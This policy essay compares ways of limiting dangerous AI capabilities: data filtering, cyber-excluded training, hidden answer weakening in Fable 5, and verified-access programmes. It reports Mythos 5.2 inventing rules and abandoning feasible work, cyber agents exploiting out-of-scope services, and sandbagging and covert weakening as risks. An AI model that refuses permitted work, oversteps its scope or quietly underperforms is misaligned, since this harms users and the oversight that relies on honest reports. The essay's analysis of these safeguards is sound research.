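Developers filter some of their training data but publish few details. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, describes filtering out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that large companies have the money for such work but are "incredibly secretive" about their training. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mention filtering disclose precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

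OpenAI also retrained the larger gpt-oss model before release to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and reported that it stayed below the High level in biology and cybersecurity. This is a useful test of the model, but it doesn't show how much the filter contributed, because OpenAI did not publish results for an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. A biology filter also doesn't remove other skills. GPT-OSS-120b, for example, was the small model that worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw in AISLE's tests.

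Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, learns from DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, and reported that the model performed poorly on these viruses. James Black and colleagues (2025) later restored part of the missing ability by training the model further on viruses that infect people. It also improved on viruses outside the new training set.

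The exclusion therefore works against people who use Evo 2 as released, but less well against people who can retrain it. The data bottleneck that O'Brien and colleagues hope for is also weaker in genomics, where researchers share most sequences publicly. Refusing requests would hardly be an alternative for a model of this kind, since it completes sequences and doesn't converse with users.

### Training choices in Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5

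Cybersecurity is a harder case because much of the skill comes from programming. When training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026 soon after Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to hold back cyber skill while improving the model at everything else. In the announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". It still gave the model safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk cyber requests.

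Opus 4.7's results are consistent with a modest effect from Anthropic's attempt to limit its cyber skills during training. Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card, describes the model as ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it in cybersecurity. Cyber skills would presumably have risen with the rest if Anthropic had done nothing. But many other things changed between the two models, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than comparing models that differ only in this treatment.

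Any pause in the improvement of Opus models' cyber skills was short. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, without its safeguards, did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests, though still far worse than Mythos Preview.

In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks", as it had with Opus 4.8. This approach leaves out relevant training instead of trying to reduce a skill. Opus 5, released in July 2026, still improved substantially at cyber tasks, which Anthropic attributes to the model's greater general ability. Anthropic gives the same explanation for the cyber skill of Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model.

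The system card for Opus 5 covers five cyber tests and a set of simulated networks run by the UK AI Security Institute. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* goes through the results:

| Test | What it measures | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Writing exploits | Close to Mythos 5 with two hours per task, further behind with six |
| OSS-Fuzz | Finding and exploiting flaws without guidance | Finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5, exploits far fewer |
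| Firefox 147 | Exploiting a web browser | Almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5; full successes about halfway between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 |
| CyScenarioBench | Multi-stage operations | Weak |
| UK AI Security Institute's networks | Attacking a small, poorly defended company network from inside | Slightly below Mythos 5, but broadly similar |

Opus 5 therefore remained at a real disadvantage in the hardest exploit work, but had almost none on the simulated networks. The Institute judged Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking a small network with weak security. Zvi thinks the Institute's tests made Opus 5 look closer to the Mythos models than it is. If the Institute is right, skipping the cyber training did little to limit Opus 5's ability to carry out the kind of attack that many smaller organisations would face.

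It is also unclear how much of Opus 5's disadvantage comes from leaving cyber tasks out of its training. Zvi suspects that the model's size contributes too, since larger models seem to gain most on the longest and most complex tasks. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to train a second Opus 5 with the cyber tasks included.

The choice did little harm to the model's other skills. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* claims the best results of any model on two tests of coding and knowledge work. So a developer can keep a model's offensive skill below its general skill, at least for a time.

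Anthropic did not treat the gap as sufficient protection. It gave the model stronger cyber safeguards than Opus 4.8 had, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5 with feature that lets users toggle between* (2026). These safeguards are nearly the same as Fable 5's, except that they allow users to look for flaws in source code. They still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more common in attacks.

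According to Zvi, Anthropic expected the classifiers to trigger 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's. On FrontierBench, a coding test, interventions fell from 42 to 5 per cent. Anthropic may also have improved the classifiers themselves, so the fall doesn't show the effect of the training choice alone. It does illustrate how a developer can leave more defensive work unblocked when the model is less able to turn a flaw into an attack.

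Zvi doubts that a smaller model without cyber training will stay safe for long. The evidence so far supports him, since Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 each gained cyber skills without targeted training. A later model could reach Mythos 5's level the same way.

### Removal compared with refusal

Refusal fails when the classifier misses a request, and removal fails to the extent that some of the skill survives. The uplift calculation used for fallback also works here. With m again the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, a malicious user's chances of success are:

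with refusal: m × p(primary) + (1 − m) × p(baseline)

with removal: p(removed)

Here p(removed) is the chance of success with the model that lacks the skill. Removal gives the lower chance when:

[p(removed) − p(baseline)] / [p(primary) − p(baseline)] < m

Removal protects better than refusal only if the share of the model's uplift that survives removal is smaller than the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses. If the classifier misses 10 per cent of harmful requests, removal has to eliminate more than 90 per cent of the uplift.

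Anthropic's 2025 filter removed about a third of the measured knowledge. If uplift fell in proportion, which is a rough assumption, two-thirds of it would remain. A classifier would do worse only if it missed more than two-thirds of harmful requests. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* brought its models' test scores close to chance and could plausibly beat a good classifier if users don't supply the missing facts themselves.

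Once a model's weights are public, anyone can strip out its refusals, so m rises to nearly 1 for a determined attacker, and almost any lasting removal of a dangerous capability is an improvement. This is the strongest argument for filtering training data. But filtering protects people only while no equally capable open-weight model has the removed capability.

Once dangerous knowledge has been removed from a hosted model, a prompt can't unlock it. The attacker has to supply it, which takes more work and some understanding of the subject. Removal also never interrupts a harmless task midway. A student who asks a biology question that a classifier might flag gets a normal answer, as long as filtering the training data left basic biology intact.

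Removing a capability during training hurts people with a legitimate need for it. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 professionals ask for help with dual-use work and a classifier flags 300 of them. If the model refuses flagged requests, those 300 don't get help, though some could get access by verifying their identity. If the capability was removed, none of the 1,000 get help, and verification wouldn't change that because the model never learned the skill.

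A developer could keep two models, one filtered for the public and one with full ability for trusted users. Rathi and Radford found that most of a filter's effect comes early in training on the missing subject. They argue that a developer could therefore teach a filtered model the dual-use material fairly cheaply instead of training a second one from scratch, while the same step would remain expensive for an attacker. This is largely because the developer already has the data and computing power. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the model filtered and giving trusted users a database of the missing material, which the model could use when it is included in the prompt. Both arrangements still leave the developer with the problem of deciding whom to trust.

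Removal also works better in some fields than in others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training text, but fails for general tendencies. For example, when other researchers filtered out toxic writing, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into producing it. Much of what a biological weapons project needs is the kind of specialised knowledge that filters handle well.

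Cyber skill is mostly hard to separate from general programming skill. A model that can read a program closely, predict how it will handle unexpected input and write code to test the prediction has most of what it needs to find a security flaw. A filter could remove descriptions of known attacks from the training data, but removing the underlying skill would make the model worse at programming, including at writing code without such flaws.

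## Weakening answers without telling the user

A provider can also weaken a model while it is running by changing how it handles particular requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it did this for requests about developing frontier language models, the most advanced ones. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but less usefully and without notifying the user. Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days, after AI researchers and developers objected.

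### The safeguard at launch

The restricted work included building systems for pre-training, setting up the infrastructure to train a model across many computers, and designing chips for machine learning. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, quotes Anthropic's original description, which names three techniques as examples:

- Prompt modification: the provider's software changes the text that the model reads, for instance by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. The user sees only their own message and the reply.
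- Steering vectors: the developer finds a pattern in the model's internal activations that accompanies a certain behaviour, often by comparing examples with and without it. It then adds or subtracts a multiple of that pattern while the model writes. If h stands for the activations at some point and v for the pattern, the model carries on from h + αv, where α sets the strength.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning: the developer trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. The provider can switch the extra weights on for some requests and off for others, so the same model can be weaker in one conversation than in the next.

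The description does not specify which of these Anthropic used or how much worse the answers became. Like fallback, this safeguard works only on requests that the provider detects.

Weakening one skill without harming others seems difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, but the company expected the launched version to have little effect outside frontier model development.

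Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would have affected at least 30 per cent of their requests. The share would be lower if they sent more traffic than average, as they probably did.

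Anthropic disclosed its restriction on frontier model development only in the 319-page system card, and it did not tell users when it applied the restriction. In the launch announcement, Anthropic left this subject off its list of restricted subjects and promised to tell users about every fallback.

### The objections and the reversal

The objections began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several prominent critics. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, suggested that the limit would hamper people who develop AI for research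 on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

On 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card the next day.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notices but thought the company should have dropped the whole category.

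### When secrecy adds protection

In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic explained why it originally chose an invisible safeguard. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly, and so release Fable 5 quickly "with very few false positives".

The point about probing is sound, because a visible block shows an attacker which attempts have failed. Suppose that someone tries 20 rewordings of a restricted request, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the classifier (an invented figure). The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. With a visible safeguard, the attacker can see which answer got through. With a hidden limit, the attacker has 20 plausible answers, of which on average one is at full strength, and has to work out which. Secrecy therefore adds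 most protection when answers are slow or expensive to check. The ratings below are judgements based on the nature of the work, not measurements:

| Request | How the person can check the answer | Protection that secrecy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a known flaw | Run it on a test machine | Very little |
| Faster code for training a model | Time it | Very little |
| Search for unknown flaws in a program | Search again with other tools, though a poor search and a sound program can look alike | Some |
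| Plan for a large training run | Carry out an expensive run | A good deal |
| Design for a biology experiment | Do weeks of laboratory work | A good deal |

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if silence makes a safeguard harder to jailbreak, Anthropic didn't use it for more dangerous subjects. In biology, one plausible reason is that the classifier flagged many harmless questions at launch. A hidden limit would have given poor answers to students and doctors who had no reason to doubt them. Those answers would also waste weeks of a vaccine researcher's time in the laboratory, just as they would for someone making a weapon.

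Secrecy also works less well against rival AI companies than against individuals, because a company can test the model systematically. If the safeguard lowered Fable 5's success rate from 70 to 60 per cent (invented figures), a standard sample-size formula suggests that about 350 tasks with the safeguard active and 350 without it would usually reveal the difference. A large company could easily run that many tasks, but a single researcher would learn almost nothing from one disappointing answer.

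In the discussion under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one commenter predicts that Chinese developers would recognise the pattern within hours and treat weakened answers as refusals. Another doubts this, because a developer that has never seen the full model do AI research has nothing to compare the weakened version with. Even so, such a developer could compare Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 did clearly worse, the safeguard would no longer be secret, so to stay hidden it can't make answers much worse than a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 would.

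Anthropic's claim about false positives is harder to assess. When it made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. One user reported a switch to Opus 4.8 after asking Fable 5 to correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. But outsiders couldn't check how narrow the hidden version was, because they couldn't see when it acted. The 0.03 per cent is Anthropic's estimate of all affected traffic, and doesn't separate correct flags from false ones. By September, Anthropic counted its visible classifier for this subject among those with its lowest false-positive rates, so a visible safeguard can apparently become fairly precise over time.

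### What a hidden limit costs users

A user who is refused can look for an answer elsewhere, and a user who is told about a fallback knows the answer is weaker. But someone who gets a secretly weakened answer may rely on it. An engineer could spend a week looking for the fault in a slow training system, or abandon a good idea because Fable 5's version of it worked badly. On the scale used earlier, where the loss to a harmless user is 1 for a refusal and 0.2 for a fallback, the loss from a mistake like this could be far greater than 1.

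Users whose answers are at full strength also lose out, because they cannot rule out that a poor answer was weakened on purpose. Suppose that 5 per cent of all answers are poor for ordinary reasons and Anthropic weakens another 0.03 per cent. Only about one poor answer in 170 is then poor on purpose, so a user who suspects the safeguard will nearly always be mistaken.

This doubt can cancel the benefit of a narrower safeguard. In another invented example, a hidden limit acts on 3 of every 10,000 requests, and a visible fallback, with its larger safety margin, acts on 30. If each intervention reduces the value of the answer to the user by 0.2, the total losses are 0.6 and 6, so the hidden limit avoids a loss of 5.4. But suppose that 100 of the 10,000 requests concern machine learning. If doubt reduces the value of each of those answers by more than 0.054, about a quarter of the loss from a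 fallback, it cancels that benefit. This estimate favors the hidden limit because it assumes that nobody relies on a weakened answer.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that its author's friends in AI safety research could not tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard and were very hesitant to use Fable 5.

Secrecy also removes a way of correcting errors. Users who notice a mistaken block can complain, and complaints have helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise. Users can't report a false positive if they don't know their answer was weakened. They also wouldn't notice if the provider gradually extended the limit to more subjects.

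Hidden limits can also distort research. If Fable 5 does badly on a test of designing training runs, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguard suppressed it. A researcher who asks Fable 5 to build a competing method for comparison might unknowingly get a weak version and publish a result that makes their own method look better than it is. Fallback to another model at least leaves a record of which model answered.

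Safety researchers worry that a misaligned model might deliberately underperform, which they call sandbagging. Anthropic considered the risk that its model could undermine research at other AI companies, and thought those companies would probably notice, partly through "clumsy or inexplicable actions". A secret safeguard that makes the model worse at the same kind of research would make such signs harder to interpret.

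### Safety and commercial interest

Anthropic's main stated reason for the safeguard was that Fable 5 could speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks but who may lack equivalent safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also told Fortune that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips, which could erode an American advantage. But its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, so the safeguard also protected Anthropic's business.

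In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert accepts that Anthropic may restrict its product and regards the visible cyber and biology filters as consistent, even if they frustrate users. He objects that Anthropic misled users in the one area where they might be its competitors, and asks why it did not use a visible classifier there too. Anthropic switched to one the next day. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

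Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, a non-profit research group, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as suggesting instead that the company with the leading model stop using it for such research while everyone else keeps access. Howard argues that the frontier would then stop advancing. The pause would last only until another company caught up, which wider access would make easier.

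The available evidence doesn't show which of the two motives led to the restriction, because either would justify it. Anthropic applied it to competitors in general, including any with strong safeguards, which fits the commercial motive somewhat better. However, a classifier that reads only a request has little information about the safeguards at the company that sent it. Anthropic had also concluded that Mythos 5 fell well short of the company's threshold for automating AI research, so it restricted this ability before its own policy required it to act. A company may reasonably act early, but when it has a commercial interest in doing so, outsiders have more reason to ask to see how it applies the restriction.

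### Disclosure after the reversal

Anthropic's change of policy covered one safeguard. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, argues that companies need general rules for inference, the stage at which a trained model answers users. It says that weakening answers without telling the user probably conflicts with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how it wants Claude to behave, which is separate from the rules it writes for classifiers. Under the constitution, Claude should be open about any failure to help fully, instead of "deceptively sandbagging its response". Training a model to follow such a principle achieves little if the provider can override it for selected requests.

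A provider could use the same techniques to make an otherwise impartial model favour a government, but only on certain questions or with certain people. Outsiders would struggle to detect a change that affected so few conversations.

Forethought proposes that companies pledge not to secretly alter a model's answers under particular conditions. Employees could then reasonably expose a company that broke its pledge. Companies could also publish a "system spec" that covers the whole product as well as the trained model. Forethought concedes that voluntary pledges offer weak protection and wants independent verification to follow.

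A pledge to avoid undisclosed interventions might have permitted Anthropic's Fable 5 safeguard, because Anthropic disclosed it in the system card. Forethought therefore also asks for prominent disclosure. Users would then know about the policy, but they would still need a notice like the one Anthropic now gives to tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

Suspicion returned in November. Anthropic disclosed that it had changed the training of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to limit some abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. It said the changes should not hinder ordinary programming, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research. Because the limit is part of the model, there is no flagged request or switch to tell the user about. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) describes complaints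 across a range of uses, including AI research.

iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), a report from a Russian-language technology site, gives the company's explanation. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic said that Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself during long tasks, then follows them so strictly that it stops doing work it could do. In Anthropic's tests on open-ended research, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63 per cent of medium-difficulty sessions. On medium and hard programming tasks, it left feasible work unfinished in 6 to 13 per cent of sessions, compared with 4 per cent for Fable 5.1.

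Arbus said that the same behaviour appeared in models without the new training, including Opus 5.5, and further tests showed that different instructions could reduce it. Both findings support his explanation, but the training changes could still have made the problem worse. To test that, Anthropic would have to compare Mythos 5.2 with a version trained without those changes. Users can't run this comparison. Arbus asked those with unfinished tasks to send Anthropic their session identifiers so that it could investigate.

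## Full capability for verified users only

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester may send a model the same request as an intruder, but they differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed to the break-in.

Trusted access programmes therefore collect evidence about the user. An approved tester gets an answer that other people don't, whereas fallback limits capability based on the request.

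Identity is easier to check than authorisation. A provider can verify a security tester's passport and employer, but it rarely sees the agreement that permits the tester to attack a particular system for a limited time. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rely on users' promises to stay within what the system's owner has allowed.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started the programme as a pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), approved users still could not use the model to steal data, create malware or test systems destructively or without permission. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Follows Anthropic in Limiting Access to Its Cyber-Focused Model* reports that in April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI gave users in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber,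 which refused less often and could analyse compiled programs without their source code.

In August, OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a wider effort called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers that screen cyber requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

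| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on these requests, because Sol's refusal training still applied. Blue may help much more with everyday defensive work, which this test doesn't cover. Approved users doing advanced work need a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

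GPT-5.6-Cyber was not clearly more capable than Sol. It did better on one test of exploit writing, but Sol did better on a harder one under the standard limits and on a test of finding and reporting flaws. GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, is a bigger step. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Approved users now get a model that is more capable as well as less likely to refuse, so approving the wrong person could lead to more damage.

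OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and requires even Red customers to get separate approval for it. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model completed 95 per cent of the tasks in a test of remote exploits. Astra refused all of them, even with Daybreak Blue.

Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they get the same treatment as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra. The same is true on the original Astra, unless their organisation also has Red. OpenAI suggests that Blue users switch to one of the models that refuse less, which is in effect a manual version of fallback.

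Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The reduced refusals are off by default, so approved users have to turn them on. Approved users may not pass their access on to customers.

### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026, Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that Anthropic had selected, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* puts the number at about 50 in May. In June, the organisations could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with the cyber safeguards lifted.

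Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic started in April, but at first it covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic added Mythos models and divided the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them as follows:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
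| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Users in every tier are still barred from mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and making any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may also block some permitted work.

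The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs proof of competence, such as accreditation or credit for finding a publicly recorded flaw. A small firm without such proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

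The engineer who wants an exploit to test a patch may still not qualify. Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access, which is meant for teams whose main work is offensive security. Someone who needs one exploit a year might have to hire a testing firm or accept the fallback model's answer.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Biologists have a separate programme. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to let a small number of researchers use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards. By September, it was offering Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to professional research. It had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, but did not say how many.

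Each programme relaxes safeguards only in its own field. A security team approved for Mythos is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards, and an approved biologist to the cyber ones. Scientists also have to be verified to get full capability. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), the company offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in August, but Fable still sent life-sciences research questions from people outside the verification programme to an Opus model.

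Credentials probably separate honest and malicious users less well in biology than in cybersecurity. The owner of a computer system can authorise a penetration test, but research on a pathogen has no equivalent target who could consent to it. In biology, Anthropic worries most about well-resourced teams that include experts. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist working for one of these programmes could have a real doctorate and university post, so checking qualifications alone would not identify them, though the government's involvement may help.

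### How verification changes the comparison

Verification lets specialists avoid false positives, which makes it easier to keep the public version strict. To illustrate with the invented figures from the earlier comparison, a harmful request does 1,000 units of harm if the primary model answers and 100 if the fallback model does. A harmless user loses 1 unit from a refusal and 0.2 from a fallback.

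Suppose that a provider receives 10 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests for exploits. At odds of 1 to 500, fallback is the best single response, and its total cost is:

10 × 100 + 5,000 × 0.2 = 2,000

Now suppose that 4,000 of the harmless requests come from verified users, who get full answers. The remaining requests have odds of 1 to 100, and refusing them becomes the best choice:

1,000 × 1 = 1,000

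The total loss falls by half, not counting the effort of applying. The public version should become stricter because most honest people who ask for exploits no longer depend on it.

The result is sensitive to mistakes in verification. If one of the 10 harmful requests comes from a verified account, the primary model's answer adds 1,000 units of harm and the policy's advantage disappears. With these numbers, giving verified users full answers is the best policy only if fewer than about one in 4,500 of their requests is harmful.

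Anthropic's current policy is similar to this example, except that it uses fallback instead of refusal for the public. Fable 5.1 sends requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scanning compiled programs to Opus models, while approved users can do some or all of this work with Mythos.

Verification could also make providers slower to fix false positives, because the specialists who complain most about a classifier are the most likely to get an exemption, and the users still subject to it have less influence. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates for defenders across frontier models and presents the new tiers as OpenAI's response.

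### Who is left out

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a red-teamer's complaint about Anthropic's safeguards, objected that Mythos was available only to organisations "hand-selected by Anthropic". It also described AI agents as greatly speeding up red-team work, which would put testers without access at a disadvantage.

Anthropic has since opened Defense Access to independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. But neither company accepts individual applications for its offensive tiers, so a skilled tester who works alone cannot get the same access as one employed by a large firm.

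According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch quoted security researchers who complained that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Defenders can run those models too, so the limits do not leave them with worse tools than the attackers, but they do lose the head start that the best closed models would give them.

Access can also depend on nationality. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to include international partners. A hospital elsewhere may run the same software and face the same attackers as an American one. Identity checks could make it easier to exclude people by nationality, which Anthropic could not reliably do when export controls forced it to suspend its models in June.

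Both companies respond partly by letting approved firms use the models on behalf of others. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners including Accenture, IBM, NCC Group and SpecterOps. The partners' customers get the results but no direct access to the model. Anthropic lets firms offer a similar managed service once it has approved their applications.

People without access also benefit when approved users repair shared software. OpenAI reported 81 serious flaws that GPT-6 Cyber had found in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla began to fix them. Those repairs protect Firefox users, but not an engineer's private server code. The benefit also depends on approved users sharing what they learn. Confidentiality terms bound Glasswing's members until May, when Anthropic said they could share information about threats outside the programme. A member of Congress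 had asked Anthropic to reconsider the terms, which it said partners had originally requested.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

Thieves have more reason to steal a verified account than an ordinary one, because it gives access to a more permissive model. Both companies therefore require stronger account security. Individual Daybreak members cannot sign in with a password or an emailed code, which a thief could steal remotely. Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys, the credentials that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. OpenAI also requires GPT-6 Cyber customers to list the network addresses from which they will use the model.

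Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself, for example by keeping access switched off until a customer's API keys meet its requirements. For others, such as background checks on staff, it relies on the applicant's word.

Account security does not stop a verified user from misusing the model. A criminal group could recruit a certified tester, and a government could set up a testing firm and wait a year. User limits reduce the number of people who could do this. Monitoring may catch them afterwards, but suspending a user who already has a working exploit is too late.

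Honest users can also cause harm if an agent attacks a system outside the agreed test. In OpenAI's tests without a deployment prompt, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting out-of-scope services 99.93 per cent of the time, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, so the failure rate fell from about one in 18 tests to one in 1,400. This helps prevent accidents, but a dishonest user can describe the victim's network as part of the test.

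### Privacy and the power to decide

Applicants give up some privacy. A researcher who works under a pseudonym has to reveal their identity to the provider, and an in-house red team has to name its leader. Anthropic also requires data retention for everyone in the programme, though some organisations are exempt. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not entitle a customer to zero data retention.

Anthropic's proposed solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps conversations in storage the customer controls and runs automated monitoring there. By default, the customer, not Anthropic, does any human review. This better protects confidential work and should still help a company catch a rogue employee. It seems less useful if the company itself is dishonest, since the people reviewing the warnings would work for it.

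The companies also decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic may withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's criteria include how far an applicant could strengthen the wider security community, which is a matter of judgement. Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic decides those applications too.

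Commercial interests complicate these decisions. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos to scan customers' code. Outside firms cannot yet get approval for a product that lets customers prompt a model that has the relaxed safeguards. Anthropic has a plausible safety reason, since it would not know who those customers were, but the rule also restricts potential competitors.

Published criteria partly address this objection. In April, OpenAI said it relied on strong identity checks to avoid making arbitrary decisions about access. Anthropic accepts credentials from outside bodies, so its staff don't have to judge every applicant's skill, but such credentials favour established firms over capable newcomers.

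### Evidence on how well verification works

OpenAI's completion rates are good evidence that verification can give users help with work that would otherwise be blocked. OpenAI quotes Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, who says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He is a partner OpenAI chose to quote, so his experience may not be typical.

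OpenAI acknowledged that approved researchers using GPT-5.5-Cyber still encountered persistent refusals. Anthropic says Red Team applications are taking longer than its two-week target because demand is high.

None of this evidence measures whether the checks keep malicious people out. To measure that, the companies would need to publish how many approved users they later removed for misuse, and how many genuine defenders they rejected. They could also test the process as they test classifiers, by paying outsiders to apply with false or borrowed credentials. The share who got through would roughly indicate how often verification fails, although a government with time and money could probably get through more often than the testers.
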